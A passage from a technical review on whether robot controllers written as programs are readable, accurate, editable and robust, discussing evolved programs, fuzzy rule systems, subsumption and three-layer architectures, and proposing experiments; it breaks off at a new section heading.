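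The simplest remedy is to limit program size. Koza normally allowed no offspring deeper than 17 levels, but a tree of two-way branches that deep can hold more than 100,000 points, so this limit does little to keep programs readable. A limit on the number of points is stricter, though it may exclude a good solution.

Another remedy is to subtract a penalty for program length from the score. In Koza's wall-following task, suppose a program 150 points long touches 40 tiles and one 20 points long touches 30. With a penalty of 0.1 per point of length, they score 25 and 28, so the worse wall follower wins. The penalty has to be small enough to avoid this but large enough to favor shorter programs.

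A programmer can also delete the useless branches after the search has finished. This leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged and is worth doing before anyone tries to read the program.

### Reynolds's controller in seven points

One of Reynolds's corridor followers shows how much a reader gains when the clutter is gone. Simplified by hand, it has seven points:

```
(% (- (obs-3/16) (obs-13/16))
   (- (obs-15/16) 2.5))
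```

The fractions are directions, in parts of a full revolution. If angles run to the left, 3/16 points 67.5 degrees to the left of straight ahead, 13/16 points the same amount to the right, and 15/16 points 22.5 degrees to the right. (If they run to the right, everything below is mirrored.) Each reading goes from 0, when nothing is in range, to 1, when an obstacle is very close. The symbol % means division, with a special rule for dividing by zero. The program therefore computes:

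turn = (left − right) / (ahead − 2.5)

The reading ahead never exceeds 1, so the denominator always lies between −2.5 and −1.5. It is never zero, so the special rule never applies. Because it is always negative, the result is negative when the left wall is closer, and the vehicle turns right, away from the wall.

The vehicle can turn by at most 0.05 revolutions, or 18 degrees, in one step. With a clear path ahead, it reaches this limit when the side readings differ by 0.05 × 2.5 = 0.125. With a wall close ahead, a difference of 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075 is enough.

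| Difference between side readings | Turn, clear path ahead | Turn, wall close ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 4.3° | 7.2° |
| 0.075 | 10.8° | 18° |
| 0.125 or more | 18° | 18° |

The difference could be as large as 1, so over most of that range the controller turns as hard as it can away from the nearer wall. The third sensor adjusts the turn only when the vehicle is nearly centred. Replacing its reading with a constant 0.5 would never change a turn by more than 4.5 degrees.

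A reader can work all this out by hand, including a case where the vehicle fails. If the corridor ends in a flat wall and the two side readings are equal, the numerator is zero and the vehicle drives straight into the wall, unless noise in the readings turns it aside.

At 18 degrees a step, the vehicle's tightest circle has a radius of about 3.2 times the distance it covers in a step. To predict whether it gets round an ordinary bend, a reader needs that distance, the width of the corridor, the shape of the bend and a formula for how the readings fall with distance, none of which is in the program. The size of the noise matters too, since errors of 0.05 in opposite directions on the two side readings make a centred vehicle turn by 14 degrees.

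The seven-point program is as intuitive as Nilsson wanted once a reader understands its sensors, and the reader can then make some firm predictions about single steps. But Brooks was right that predicting the robot's run also requires a description of the corridor.

### Kohler's measures of readability

Nilsson, Koza and Reynolds judged their own programs. No known study from the period tested whether outsiders could predict a robot's behaviour by reading its program, though a small one may exist in a thesis or workshop paper.

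Such studies are expensive, so Kohler and colleagues looked for measures that don't need people. They trained simple controllers to copy neural networks already trained on standard control tasks, simulated walking robots and Atari games. The method that generally worked best lets the simple controller act, records the action the network would have taken in each situation, and refits the controller to the growing set of examples.

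Kohler and colleagues produced about 40,000 policies of four kinds: weighted sums, decision trees that test one reading at a time, trees that test weighted sums of readings, and small neural networks. They then "unfolded" each policy, rewriting it as plain Python with every operation written out in order. They measured the time the computer took to choose an action and the program's size in bytes, as proxies for the work of tracing one decision and of reading the whole program.

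Unfolding was essential because without it, policies of the same kind got almost the same score however many parameters they had, since the software libraries hid the difference. After unfolding, ordinary trees scored as easier to trace than networks, which agrees with earlier user studies of classification programs. When measured by size, however, a network could score better than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

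No kind of policy was best for every task. The best compromise between reward and simplicity was a small network for landing a spacecraft and a tree for the video game Pong. The number of inputs mattered a great deal. Some fairly simple policies could play Pong, which has 20 inputs in the version tested, but none of the policies solved the submarine game Seaquest, which has 180.

These measures are useful for comparing thousands of policies, but they can't show whether a person understands one. Changing a variable's name from "x7" to "distance_to_wall" helps a reader but worsens the size score because it makes the file larger. A branch that never runs adds to the size but takes no time. Reynolds's seven points would score very well on both measures, but neither score would indicate whether a reader can foresee a crash at the end of the corridor. Kohler and colleagues also added up the computing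 time over whole runs, which did not alter the trade-offs, but that total still doesn't measure whether a reader can predict where the calculations lead.

### Tests with people

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two ways to test understanding. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees one case explained and then predicts what happens when the input changes.

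*ReShap* tested forward simulation of a single step with 50 people, using one decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man and four situations. The tree's inputs were numbers from a neural network, with no plain meaning. One question gave feature 2 as 6,909.615, feature 4 as 2,007.798 and feature 12 as 15,111.683. Participants only had to compare numbers with thresholds and follow the branches, so someone who had never seen the game could have answered every question correctly. Their answers are therefore weak evidence about whether people can predict where Ms. Pac-Man will go.

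*HiBRIDGE* (2026) comes closer to the question with an online study in which 20 participants tried to predict the decisions of a robot that talks with groups of people. Their accuracy was about the same whether they had no explanation, a flat one or a layered one. One possible reason is that several behaviours were often plausible at once. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and they read explanations of the robot's decisions instead of its program. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an explanation that makes sense also helps people to predict.

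People's preferences are not a reliable guide either. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), 30 people used three kinds of explanation. They liked decision trees least and took longest over them, but made fewer consecutive mistakes with them. Explanations in ordinary language did better on most other measures.

People may also find a notation readable partly because they already know it. Most practitioners surveyed for *Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems* (2026) said that behavior trees made a robot's mission easier to understand, but one preferred state machines and another pointed out that colleagues knew state machines better. The practitioners were giving their opinions and did not have to predict what a robot would do.

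### An experiment that would settle it

In one study in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), people watched 20 steps of an agent that followed a handwritten script, then predicted its next five actions without seeing the script. A test of whether readers can predict a robot from its program could reuse much of this procedure, but it would need to add a comparison group that can read the script.

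A decisive experiment would divide programmers at random into five groups. All of them would know the robot's task, and each group would receive something different:

- nothing more
- a recording of the robot in another room
- the program, with an explanation of its sensors and commands
- a plan of the new room
- the program, the explanation and the plan

Everyone would then predict whether the robot reaches its goal in the new room, where it gets stuck, and what changes after a specified edit to one rule. The researchers would run the robot many times and score the predictions against the results. The readers should be people, because language models standing in for them can bypass the explanation, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* found.

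If the program alone improved readers' predictions of whole runs, Nilsson's claim would hold for readers as well as programmers. If the program helped only when readers also had the plan, and the two together helped more than the plan alone, Brooks would be right about what the text lacks. If the program helped no more than a recording, that would weaken the whole case for readable policies.

The experiment would have to be larger than the recent ones. Detecting a rise from 60 to 70 per cent correct by the usual statistical standards would take about 360 independent answers per group, or 12 from each of 30 people. One person's answers tend to be similar, so each group would need more than 30 people. The programs should also vary in length, from Nilsson's three lines to an evolved program with and without its useless branches, because good results on a three-line program would be weak evidence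 about a program of 207 points.

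## Does a more accurate controller have to be harder to read?

A program can be easy to read and still drive the robot badly. Fuzzy control researchers ran into this problem early and have studied it more closely than anyone else. Their controllers began as short lists of rules in plain words, but often became unreadable once computers started to improve them.

### Too many rules, or misleading words

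Suppose the dock robot has eight range finders, and its designer describes each distance with one of five words, from "very near" to "very far". A full table has one rule for every combination of words, or 5⁸ = 390,625 rules. Reading one every ten seconds, day and night, would take about 45 days.

More words allow finer control. If the words are evenly spaced and overlap, the controller's output runs in roughly straight lines from one rule's command to the next. Going from five words to nine halves the spacing, which cuts the largest error to about a quarter when the ideal command follows a smooth curve. A robot with one sensor needs only four more rules, but the table for eight sensors grows to about 43 million rules, 110 times as many as before.

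Designers usually avoid this growth by giving the controller fewer inputs. *Learning Fuzzy Controllers in Mobile Robotics with Embedded Preprocessing* (Rodríguez-Fdez, Mucientes and Bugarín, 2014) describes the normal procedure, in which an expert decides how to turn the raw sensor readings into a few meaningful quantities and a computer then learns rules about them. In *Quick Design of Fuzzy Controllers With Good Interpretability in Mobile Robotics*, Mucientes and Casillas (2007) reduced a robot's sonar readings to four inputs for following a wall on its right: the distance to that wall, the robot's position between the right and left walls, its speed, and its angle to the wall. With three or four words to describe each input, a full table has only about 100 rules. However, part of the controller is now in the code that computes the four inputs, where someone reading the rules won't see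 it.

The other way to gain accuracy is to keep the rules few and let a computer adjust what their words mean. If the only aim is to fit the data, the computer might stretch "near" until it fades out at 2 metres instead of 1, and make "far" rise from 0 at 0.4 metres to 1 at 1.1. A wall 0.9 metres away is then near to degree 0.65 and far to degree 0.71. Some methods even adjust the words separately for each rule, so "near" can mean different things in different rules. *Special issue on interpretable fuzzy systems* (2011), a journal editorial, warned that fuzzy systems can become black boxes without careful design.

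Hoffmann limited the damage by scaling all the distances together. A more recent controller, in *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026), has 20 rules built from nine shared words. "Long" has the same membership function in all ten rules that contain it, so a reader only has to learn its meaning once.

### Measuring more than the number of rules

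Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera (2011), in *Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems*, sorted the measures that researchers had proposed into four groups. They separated complexity from meaning, and the list of rules from the "partitions", which are the sets of words that divide up each input. The main measures are:

| | List of rules | Words for each input |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Number of rules; number of conditions | Number of membership functions; number of inputs |
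| Meaning | Similar conditions lead to similar actions; few rules apply at once | Every reading fits some word; each word fits some reading fully; the words are easy to tell apart; the degrees add up to about 1 |

Most studies used measures of complexity, especially the number of rules. Gacto and colleagues considered the total number of conditions a more complete measure, because it also reflects the length of each rule. They found no widely accepted measures of meaning.

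Two small controllers show how much we can miss by looking only at complexity. Controller A is the pair of rules from the earlier example, in which the dock robot has a wall on its right. Controller B is invented for comparison.

- **A:** If the wall is near, turn 30 degrees left. If it is far, do not turn. Between 0.3 and 1.0 metres, "near" falls from 1 to 0 and "far" rises from 0 to 1.
- **B:** If the wall is near, turn 60 degrees left. If it is far, turn 30 degrees right. Over the same distances, "near" falls from 2/3 to 1/3 and "far" rises from 1/3 to 2/3.

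At 0.6 metres, A turns the robot 17 degrees left, as before. B turns it 0.524 × 60 − 0.476 × 30, which is also 17 degrees left. The two agree at every distance. If n is the degree of "near" in A, then B's degrees are (1 + n)/3 and (2 − n)/3, and its turn is

60(1 + n)/3 − 30(2 − n)/3 = 30n

which is A's turn.

Both controllers have two rules, two conditions, two membership functions and one input. But anyone reading B would expect the robot to turn right when the wall is far, and it never does. The measures of meaning reveal the problem, because in B no distance is fully "near", the two words are hard to tell apart, and both rules apply all the time. A is easier to read and no less accurate. A search that scored only error and the number of rules would be as likely to return B as A.

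### Breeding a range of controllers

If readability and accuracy do conflict, a designer has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. The simplest method is to combine them in a single score, as with the length penalty on evolved programs. The designer then has to choose the size of the penalty before knowing how much it will reduce accuracy.

Multi-objective evolution gives each controller separate scores, such as its error and its number of rules. One controller beats another only if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The search keeps the unbeaten controllers, breeds from them, and repeats. It ends with a range of controllers, from short and rough to long and accurate, and only then does the designer choose one. *An empirical study on interpretability indexes through multi-objective evolutionary algorithms* used this method with two measures of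 readability, one being the average number of rules that apply at once. Gacto and colleagues favoured the method because it can handle accuracy, complexity and meaning together.

Published results for a wall follower can illustrate the sorting. Mucientes, Alcalá-Fdez and colleagues (2010), in *A case study for learning behaviors in mobile robotics*, used a single score with six sizes of penalty, which gave six controllers. The robot was supposed to stay 50 centimetres from the wall and travel at up to 60 centimetres a second. Its error was 0.9 times the difference between its average distance and 50, plus 0.1 times the difference between its average speed and 60. These are the errors on three simulated courses:

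| Rules | Course 1 | Course 2 | Course 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 5.88 | 5.03 | 3.17 | 4.69 |
| 67 | 4.97 | 3.06 | 5.49 | 4.51 |
| **64** | 3.19 | 3.36 | 2.62 | **3.06** |
| 59 | 3.03 | 8.71 | 3.78 | 5.17 |
| **58** | 5.09 | 4.28 | 2.68 | **4.02** |
| **52** | 5.36 | 4.42 | 8.01 | **5.93** |

For every controller except the three in bold, another is both shorter and more accurate on average. Among those three, fewer rules mean more error. But the two longest controllers are less accurate than the one with 64 rules, so adding rules did not always reduce error. The results are also noisy. The controller with 59 rules was the best of the six on the first course and the worst on the second, so testing it on only one course would have been misleading. Across all their tests, Mucientes and colleagues found no penalty size that was consistently best.

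In 2007, Mucientes and Casillas had found a clearer loss of performance. When they raised the penalty, their controller shrank from 52 rules to 40, but the robot became much slower on three of six simulated courses and did worse at keeping its distance on four.

### Four wall followers on a physical robot

The 2010 study also compared four ways of writing the rules. The simplest, COR, builds every rule from the same set of words. WCOR adds a weight between 0 and 1 to each rule, which sets how much the rule counts. HSWLR adds a second, finer set of words for situations where the coarse ones work badly. TSK gives each rule its own membership functions, and its rules end in a formula instead of a word. Mucientes and colleagues graded each method's readability themselves, without testing it on readers.

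| Method | Readability grade | Rules | Total error, four simulated buildings | Error, physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COR | Excellent | 88 | 28.73 | 8.32 |
| WCOR | Good | 81 | 24.96 | 3.40 |
| HSWLR | Fair | 76 | 30.56 | 7.09 |
| TSK | Poor | 120 | 23.62 | 6.23 |

The more accurate controller was not always harder to read. Errors did not fall steadily from COR, the easiest to read, to TSK, the hardest. TSK was the most accurate in simulation, but only 5 per cent better than WCOR, and WCOR did best on the physical robot. HSWLR was harder to read than WCOR and less accurate in both tests. The robot was a Pioneer with a laser range finder, and it ran the controllers without further adjustment after they had been learned on a computer.

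The ranking on the robot is uncertain because it rests on one controller per method and three laps each. The error measure is also flawed because it uses the average distance over a lap, so a robot that weaves between 40 and 60 centimetres from the wall can score as well as one that stays at 50. Mucientes and colleagues acknowledged that the only way to judge the robot properly was to watch it.

A second task, following a moving object in simulation, gave better support for the trade-off. TSK produced the most accurate controller on four of five paths, with 164 to 185 rules against WCOR's 94 to 134. But TSK's results varied far more. On a zigzag path, the errors of six TSK controllers ranged from 22.6 to 36.1, while WCOR's ranged from 26.5 to 30.7. A designer could therefore benefit from TSK, the harder notation to read, only by testing enough controllers to find a good one.

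An earlier comparison goes against the trade-off. In 2007 Mucientes and Casillas compared their controller, which had 52 rules with shared words, with one that had 46 rules, each with its own fuzzy sets. The controller with shared words drove the simulated robot 9 to 36 per cent faster on all six courses, and kept its distance about as well or better on most of them. The other controller would seem more readable if judged by its number of rules. However, the two were produced by different search methods, so a better search may explain the results, rather than the shared words.

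### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Outside fuzzy control, the best-known critic of the supposed trade-off is Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She criticises, for example, a graph that DARPA published when it announced a research programme on explainable AI. The graph shows accuracy falling as methods become easier to explain, but its axes have no units and it was not based on data. Rudin adds that comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a neural network from 2018 would be unfair anyway.

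Rudin's evidence comes mainly from prediction. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, uses more than 130 factors. A list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent on the same data. The larger gains came when the researchers could understand a result, find a mistake in the data or their assumptions, and try again. In such cases readability improves accuracy, as it did when Assilian corrected the rules for the steam engine.

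Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides measure different things. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later review that Rudin co-wrote, found "no scientific evidence for a general tradeoff" between accuracy and interpretability. But it accepted that accuracy almost always conflicts with sparsity, meaning how few parts a model has, especially when the model is extremely small. Fuzzy-logic researchers who counted rules were measuring sparsity, so both sides should expect the wall follower to have lost speed when it was cut to 40 rules. That loss does not show that using clear words in the rules makes a controller perform worse.

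Evidence from other kinds of data is mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 classification tasks from drug research in which opaque models were only slightly more accurate than readable ones. It also describes a public policy study that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and readability.

Rudin limits the claim about simple models to structured data with meaningful features. A defendant's age or number of past crimes is already meaningful, but a robot's sonar readings or camera image must first be converted into something like the distance to a wall. A robot's errors also affect its later inputs, because a wrong turn changes what it senses afterwards, whereas a wrong prediction about one defendant does not alter the facts about the next. A controller that is 1 per cent less accurate at each step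 may therefore take the robot somewhere quite different.

### Recent rule-based policies

*Interpretable Fuzzy Inference for UAV Target Tracking Using Bounding-Box Geometry* (Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) compares two controllers that estimate how far a drone should turn to face a ground vehicle. Both use the position, size and shape of the box that a vision program draws around the vehicle. They share a structure of 27 rules, whose conditions describe each input with one of three words. Each rule ends in a word in the Mamdani version and in a formula with four numbers in the Takagi–Sugeno version, for a total of 108 numbers.

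The version with formulas was more accurate, with an average error of 0.14 degrees, though the version with words was slightly better at choosing the direction of the turn. There seems to be a real trade-off between accuracy and readability, which comparing only the number of rules would have missed. But a computer had fitted the 108 numbers in the formulas to the data, while the rules in the other version followed a fixed design. Some of the gain may come from the fitting, much as Elkan argued that tuning explained the success of fuzzy control. Neither controller ever flew the drone. Ahmari and colleagues also divided recorded images at random into training and test sets, so nearly identical images from the same flight could have ended up in both.

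On easy tasks, a simple policy can perform almost as well as a neural network. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) replaced neural networks with weighted sums of the inputs and got comparable results on a version of the pendulum-balancing task and on a task where a car has to rock its way out of a valley. The car task is a weak test, because small mistakes do little harm there. The readable racing programs, by contrast, were slower than the networks on their training tracks, and Kohler and colleagues found that the best compromise differed from task to task.

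Like the early fuzzy studies, most of this recent work measures size and neglects meaning. *BASIL* (2025) evolves lists of rules and lowers a list's score for each condition it contains. *ORCAID* (2026) extracts if-then rules from neural networks and measures their readability by the number of parameters. Neither measure would distinguish controller A from controller B.

*On-Policy Optimization of ANFIS Policies Using Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) trains fuzzy rules the way others train neural networks, and the training adjusts the membership functions that define the rules' words. At the start, the centres of these functions are typically within about 0.1 of zero, while their widths are between 0.25 and 0.75, so the words overlap almost completely. High reward after training is not evidence that the words have separated enough for a person to tell them apart. The study leaves the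 question of how many rules to keep to future work.

### A comparison that would settle it for robots

A decisive test would keep the task, inputs and computing time the same and vary only the form of the controller: rules with shared words, rules with freely adjusted words, rules that end in formulas, and a neural network. Researchers would train each kind at several sizes and about ten times from different random starts, because one lucky controller can make a method look better than it is.

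They would then run the controllers on a physical robot in rooms not used for training or selection, and measure the error at every moment instead of averaging the distance first. Three laps are too few, because in the 2010 study COR's average distance per lap had a standard deviation of 3.8 centimetres. If other controllers varied as much, detecting a difference of 2 centimetres by the usual statistical standards would take about 55 laps each, or less than two hours per controller at two minutes a lap.

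People who had not built the controllers would have to judge their readability by predicting what the robot does, since no formula for readability is widely accepted. Finally, engineers would get a fixed number of hours to improve each controller, and the robot would run another round of laps in new rooms. If the controllers with shared words did as well as the others from the start, there would be no trade-off for that task. If they started behind and caught up after the engineers' revisions, Rudin's argument would still hold, and readability would require more working hours rather than a loss of accuracy. If they stayed behind, the fuzzy-logic researchers who accepted the trade-off would be right, and the gap would measure how much accuracy a designer gives up for clearer words.

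## Can one part be changed without breaking the rest?

Engineers usually have to edit a working controller later, when they move a sensor, add a task or find a fault. In 1986 Brooks advised them to leave each finished layer unchanged and add anything new in a layer above it. Hu, Zhang and Baier still list ease of editing among the reasons for writing policies as programs.

Brooks's promise was the narrower one. It covered additions above a finished layer, whereas today's advocates mean that a person can change any part.

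### An aircraft flown by layers

By 1991, Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone of the US Naval Research Laboratory had used subsumption to build a controller that flew a simulated plane from take-off to landing. But they called the method "not sufficiently modular", in a passage that Gat quotes at length. The upper layers interfered with the inner workings of the lower ones, so nobody could design the layers independently. Even a small change to a low-level behaviour, or to the vehicle itself, meant redesigning the whole controller.

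In Brooks's robot Allen, editing only level 0 can also change what level 1 does, because level 1 takes the push away from obstacles that level 0 calculates and adds it to the pull of a heading. Between 1985 and 1986, Brooks changed the push from falling with the fifth power of distance to falling with the square. In the invented units of the earlier example, the robot gets no command when a chair is straight ahead and the push is between 1 and 3. That happens between 0.80 metres and 1 metre from the chair under the old law, and between 0.58 metres and 1 metre under the new one, so the zone in which the robot stands still more than doubles.

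Brooks proposed that modules should send each other fewer messages and "communicate through the world", with one module sensing the effects of another's actions. Hartley and Pipitone found this useful only in a few cases, because very similar situations can call for different actions. For example, an aircraft rolling along a runway at 100 kilometres an hour may be about to take off, in which case it needs full throttle, or it may have just landed, in which case full throttle would be dangerous.

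They also found that ranking one behaviour above another was sometimes artificial, and that the lower one should sometimes take priority. For instance, a layer that prevents stalls should be able to override one that controls climbing.

### Herbert and the soda cans

Connell's robot Herbert, which roamed the offices around Brooks's laboratory looking for soda cans to take away, relied heavily on communication through the world. Fifteen separate behaviours controlled its arm. Brooks explained in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that Herbert's modules sent each other no messages. Each one read the sensors and sent commands to a network that settled conflicts.

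One module drove Herbert towards anything shaped like a table. Another module, which was more likely to detect a can near a table, turned the robot to face the can. The arm reached out when the robot was stationary, and the fingers closed when something interrupted an infrared beam between them. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and the arm would retract as if the robot had found the can itself.

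This design makes some changes easy. A new can detector only has to stop the robot in front of a can, because the arm reaches out when the robot is stationary. But the arm still depends on the modules that stop the robot, and no wire in the program shows this. If an engineer adds a behaviour that makes Herbert stop to let people pass, the arm will reach out towards them.

Gat called Herbert "very unreliable" and wrote that there was no record of it completing a whole can retrieval flawlessly. In 1998 Gat also wrote that no subsumption robot had matched Herbert's abilities since. A missing record is weaker evidence than a count of failures, but it still suggests that Herbert was unreliable, because its makers were keen to show the robot.

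Gat suggested that subsumption lacked ways to manage complexity, and cited Hartley and Pipitone's criticism as support. Their main complaint, that modules reach inside one another, fits the robot Herbert poorly because its modules did not do this. Their remarks about communicating through the world fit Herbert better.

### Layers that give advice

Gat contrasts Herbert with Tooth, a robot from 1989 that was 30 centimetres long. Tooth searched for styrofoam cups, picked them up and carried them to a light bulb, which served as a beacon. Each of its two processors had about 2,000 bytes of memory.

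A year later, Rocky III used the same method of control to do a similar job outdoors. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built it as a prototype for exploring Mars. According to *Rocky Micro-Rovers*, from the KISS Institute for Practical Robotics, it could travel dozens of metres, find soft soil, scoop some up, and put it in a box on a simulated lander. JPL reported a successful test in the mountains south of Death Valley, where the ground closely resembles that at the two Viking landing sites on Mars.

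Tooth and Rocky III also had layers, but their higher layers gave the lower ones input or advice instead of replacing their results. For example, to bring the robot back to its beacon, a higher layer can supply a preferred heading, which the lower layer follows while avoiding obstacles. An engineer can then change the obstacle sensors and rewrite the lower layer, and the higher layer will still work as long as the new code accepts a heading. Allen's level 2 had already passed headings down in a similar way, so the difference from subsumption is partly one of degree.

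Gat reports that Tooth and Rocky III ran "many dozens of trials without failing". The KISS Institute for Practical Robotics credits Rocky III with dozens of missions and dozens of indoor demonstrations, but gives no failure rate. Neither account is independent, because Gat worked on Rocky III and so did David Miller, one of the institute's founders. A robot that fails on average once in every 12 runs has about a 4 per cent chance of completing 36 runs in a row. Completing 36 runs without a failure therefore makes a much higher failure rate unlikely, but it can't show that the robot almost never fails.

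The comparison with Herbert is also uneven, as Gat acknowledged. Herbert had to find its cans with a laser vision system, a much more ambitious task than Tooth's. The robots differed in both their sensors and their layers, and either difference could explain the gap.

A reliable robot can still be hard to change. Gat considered it a serious drawback that giving Tooth and Rocky III a new task meant rewriting their control program.

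### Sorting the layers by what they remember

The three-layer architecture was a response to this drawback. Its bottom layer, the controller, contains a library of simple behaviours, such as following a wall. A sequencer chooses which behaviours to run and supplies their settings. A deliberator does the slow computations, such as planning a route. To change the robot's task, an engineer rewrites the sequencer's instructions and reuses the behaviours.

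Gat's reason for having exactly three layers is that programs use stored information in three ways. The robot Alfred, which Gat entered in a 1993 contest, had all three:

| Layer | What it stores | Example from Alfred |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Little or nothing, and only briefly | Remembers a collision for a few seconds while backing away |
| Sequencer | Memories of the past | Keeps track of which doors it has tried |
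| Deliberator | Predictions about the future | Plans a path through a maze |

Keeping these kinds of information separate limits the damage when one is out of date. If the planner sends Alfred down a blocked passage, the controller still stops it at the obstacle, because the controller uses current sensor readings.

Gat also required each behaviour to detect its own failures. *On the Role of Stored Internal State in the Control of Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Gat, 1993) had already called for a mechanism to detect failures and recover from them. When Alfred followed a wall, for instance, it stopped if it had travelled more than two metres without a valid sonar reading. The sequencer can then try something else. Because the sequencer doesn't depend on how wall-following works, an engineer can rewrite wall-following without changing the sequencer.

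Alfred provides some evidence that this worked. At a contest, it came second in an event that required robots to find their way out of a furnished office. It was the only robot to complete the other event, which involved working out where it was in a maze, finding a coffeepot and delivering it. However, it had no sensor for coffeepots, so somebody had to tell it when one was near. The basic behaviours took fewer than 200 lines of code, and one person wrote all the contest-specific code in three days. Nobody timed the same job on a subsumption robot, so we don't know how much of the speed came from the architecture and how much from the programmer.

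Another research group replaced its entire sequencer with a different system, called RAPs. This suggests that an engineer can replace a whole layer, though Gat doesn't say how much of the rest the group had to change.

Even Gat's own layers were not cleanly separated. Alfred's response to a collision belonged in the sequencer, but Gat put it in the controller because the robot had to back up quickly to relieve the strain on its motors. Gat had also designed a language, ALFA, to enforce the rules for the controller. Programmers could still break the rules in ALFA, and it made some legitimate things harder to do. Gat gave it up for ordinary languages and "a little self-discipline".

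### What Brooks changed

Brooks had changed his methods before Hartley and Pipitone published. His 1990 Behavior Language used declared connections, which kept new layers out of the internals of old ones, and "default" connections, which dealt with the complaint about priorities.

Declared connections don't solve every problem. If Allen's push were a declared output, changing the force law would still disrupt level 1, because the same connection would carry a number with a different meaning.

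Brooks could also cite the walking robot Genghis. It had trouble on steep tilts, which he corrected by adding a layer instead of editing the faulty one. But this leaves the fault in the program, and anyone who later edits the faulty layer has to know about the added layer that compensates for it.

A later method from the same laboratory no longer keeps finished parts fixed. Bryson (2001), in *Intelligence by Design*, credits Brooks's work as an inspiration but recommends that the designer alternate between extending what the robot or program can do and simplifying the whole design, revising older parts where necessary. Bryson argues that this makes a controller easier to maintain and extend.

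Gat points out in Brooks's favour that Hartley and Pipitone judged subsumption only as a way to engineer controllers. Brooks also meant it as a theory of intelligence, and such a theory doesn't have to be convenient for programmers.

### An error that feedback hides

Teleo-reactive programs are more cleanly separated than Allen's layers. One program calls another by name and passes it parameters, without accessing its internals. Nilsson still found them hard to debug, because a program with an error in it could work rather well until a larger program used it.

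For example, suppose the dock robot's compass used to sit crookedly, so the code that reads it adds a correction of 20 degrees. If somebody straightens the compass but forgets to remove the correction, the robot will always head 20 degrees to the right of the dock.

The goto program hides this error almost completely because it keeps turning the robot as the direction to the dock shifts. The robot follows a gentle spiral that ends at the dock. It approaches the dock at cos 20°, or 94 per cent, of its driving speed, so from 5 metres away it travels 5.32 metres. At 0.2 metres a second, that takes an extra 1.6 seconds. The robot will therefore pass any test that checks only whether it arrives.

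Now an engineer writes a program that plugs the robot in:

```
charge
  plugged in                        → do nothing
  within half a metre of the dock   → move
  true                              → goto(dock)
```

The second rule drives straight ahead because the robot's estimate of its position is too coarse for steering at close range. This is reasonable if goto leaves the robot facing the dock. Here the robot faces 20 degrees to the right of it, so over half a metre it misses by 0.5 × sin 20°, or 17 centimetres, and pushes against the wall beside the dock. The second rule keeps the wheels turning because the robot is still within half a metre of the dock.

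All three lines of the new program are correct, and goto has passed its tests, so the engineer is likely to look in the wrong place. A hasty repair, such as adding a 20-degree left turn before the final push, would let the robot plug in but make the program depend on the error. When somebody later removes the old compass correction, the robot will miss the dock on the other side.

A better test of goto would check the robot's true heading as well as its arrival. Nilsson suggested an automatic check for the regression property, but it would miss a compass error if its model of the robot's actions assumed an accurate compass.

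### Counting what an edit breaks

Brooks, Gat, and Hartley and Pipitone all drew on experience with controllers they had built. More recently, Kuroki and colleagues found that a language model's revisions more than doubled its programs' success rate on kitchen tasks. This evidence is indirect because it covers the same tasks the revisions targeted, so it doesn't show whether a change for one task damages another.

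In the experiment by Berenz, Kim and Schölkopf, a language model reused far more of its code for a second robot behaviour when it had a page of design guidelines. The programming language was the same with and without the guidelines, which fits Gat's conclusion that discipline matters more than a language that tries to enforce it.

A direct test would start with four controllers for one robot that perform about equally well on the same tasks: subsumption layers, a T-R program, a three-layer program and a neural network. Someone who had built none of them would list changes to make, such as replacing a sensor, adding a task and correcting a low-level fault. Engineers new to the code would then make each change by editing the programs and retraining the network.

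For each change, researchers would record the hours of work, the number of modules the engineers had to open, and the robot's success rate at its old tasks before and after. The engineers should not see the final tests in advance, because they could tune the controller to pass them. If a robot succeeds at an old task 95 per cent of the time, researchers would need about 140 runs before the change and 140 after it to detect a fall to 85 per cent by the usual statistical standards.

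Adding a task would test Brooks's promise, which holds if engineers can do so without changing the old modules or breaking the old tasks. Replacing a sensor would test Hartley and Pipitone's complaint. If they were right, engineers using subsumption would have to change modules in layer after layer above the sensor, while engineers using the three-layer design would make most of their changes in the controller.

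The comparison includes a network because retraining can also damage old skills. Programs can lose some of the robot's old abilities and still count as easier to edit, as long as they lose fewer than the network does for the same amount of work.

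## Does robustness come from the program or from its inputs and tests?

People who build controllers as programs have usually attributed the programs' robustness to their form. Nilsson pointed to constant feedback and Brooks to layers that keep running when a higher one fails, while today's advocates point to short programs with few parts. A rival explanation is that robustness comes from the choices people make around the program: which sensor readings it receives, what its score rewards, and how varied its tests are. An engineer who wants a robust robot should write or search for programs if form matters most, but can keep a neural network and train it better if those choices matter most.

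### From simulator to robot

Brooks warned in *Artificial Life and Real Robots* (1992) that programs that work well on simulated robots will almost certainly fail on physical ones. Real sensors and motors behave differently from simulated ones, and their dynamics are very hard to simulate. Researchers call the resulting loss of performance the reality gap.

Nilsson's group needed few changes to move its corridor-following programs from simulator to robot, which is evidence against such a strong warning. Feedback plausibly explains why so few were needed. If the physical robot turns more slowly than the simulated one, a program that turns for a fixed time stops short, while a program that turns until the heading is right only takes a little longer.

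However, feedback corrects only errors that the sensors detect. Corridor following is also fairly tolerant of errors, the simulator was built for that robot, and the group had no program without feedback for comparison.

### What exact tests breed

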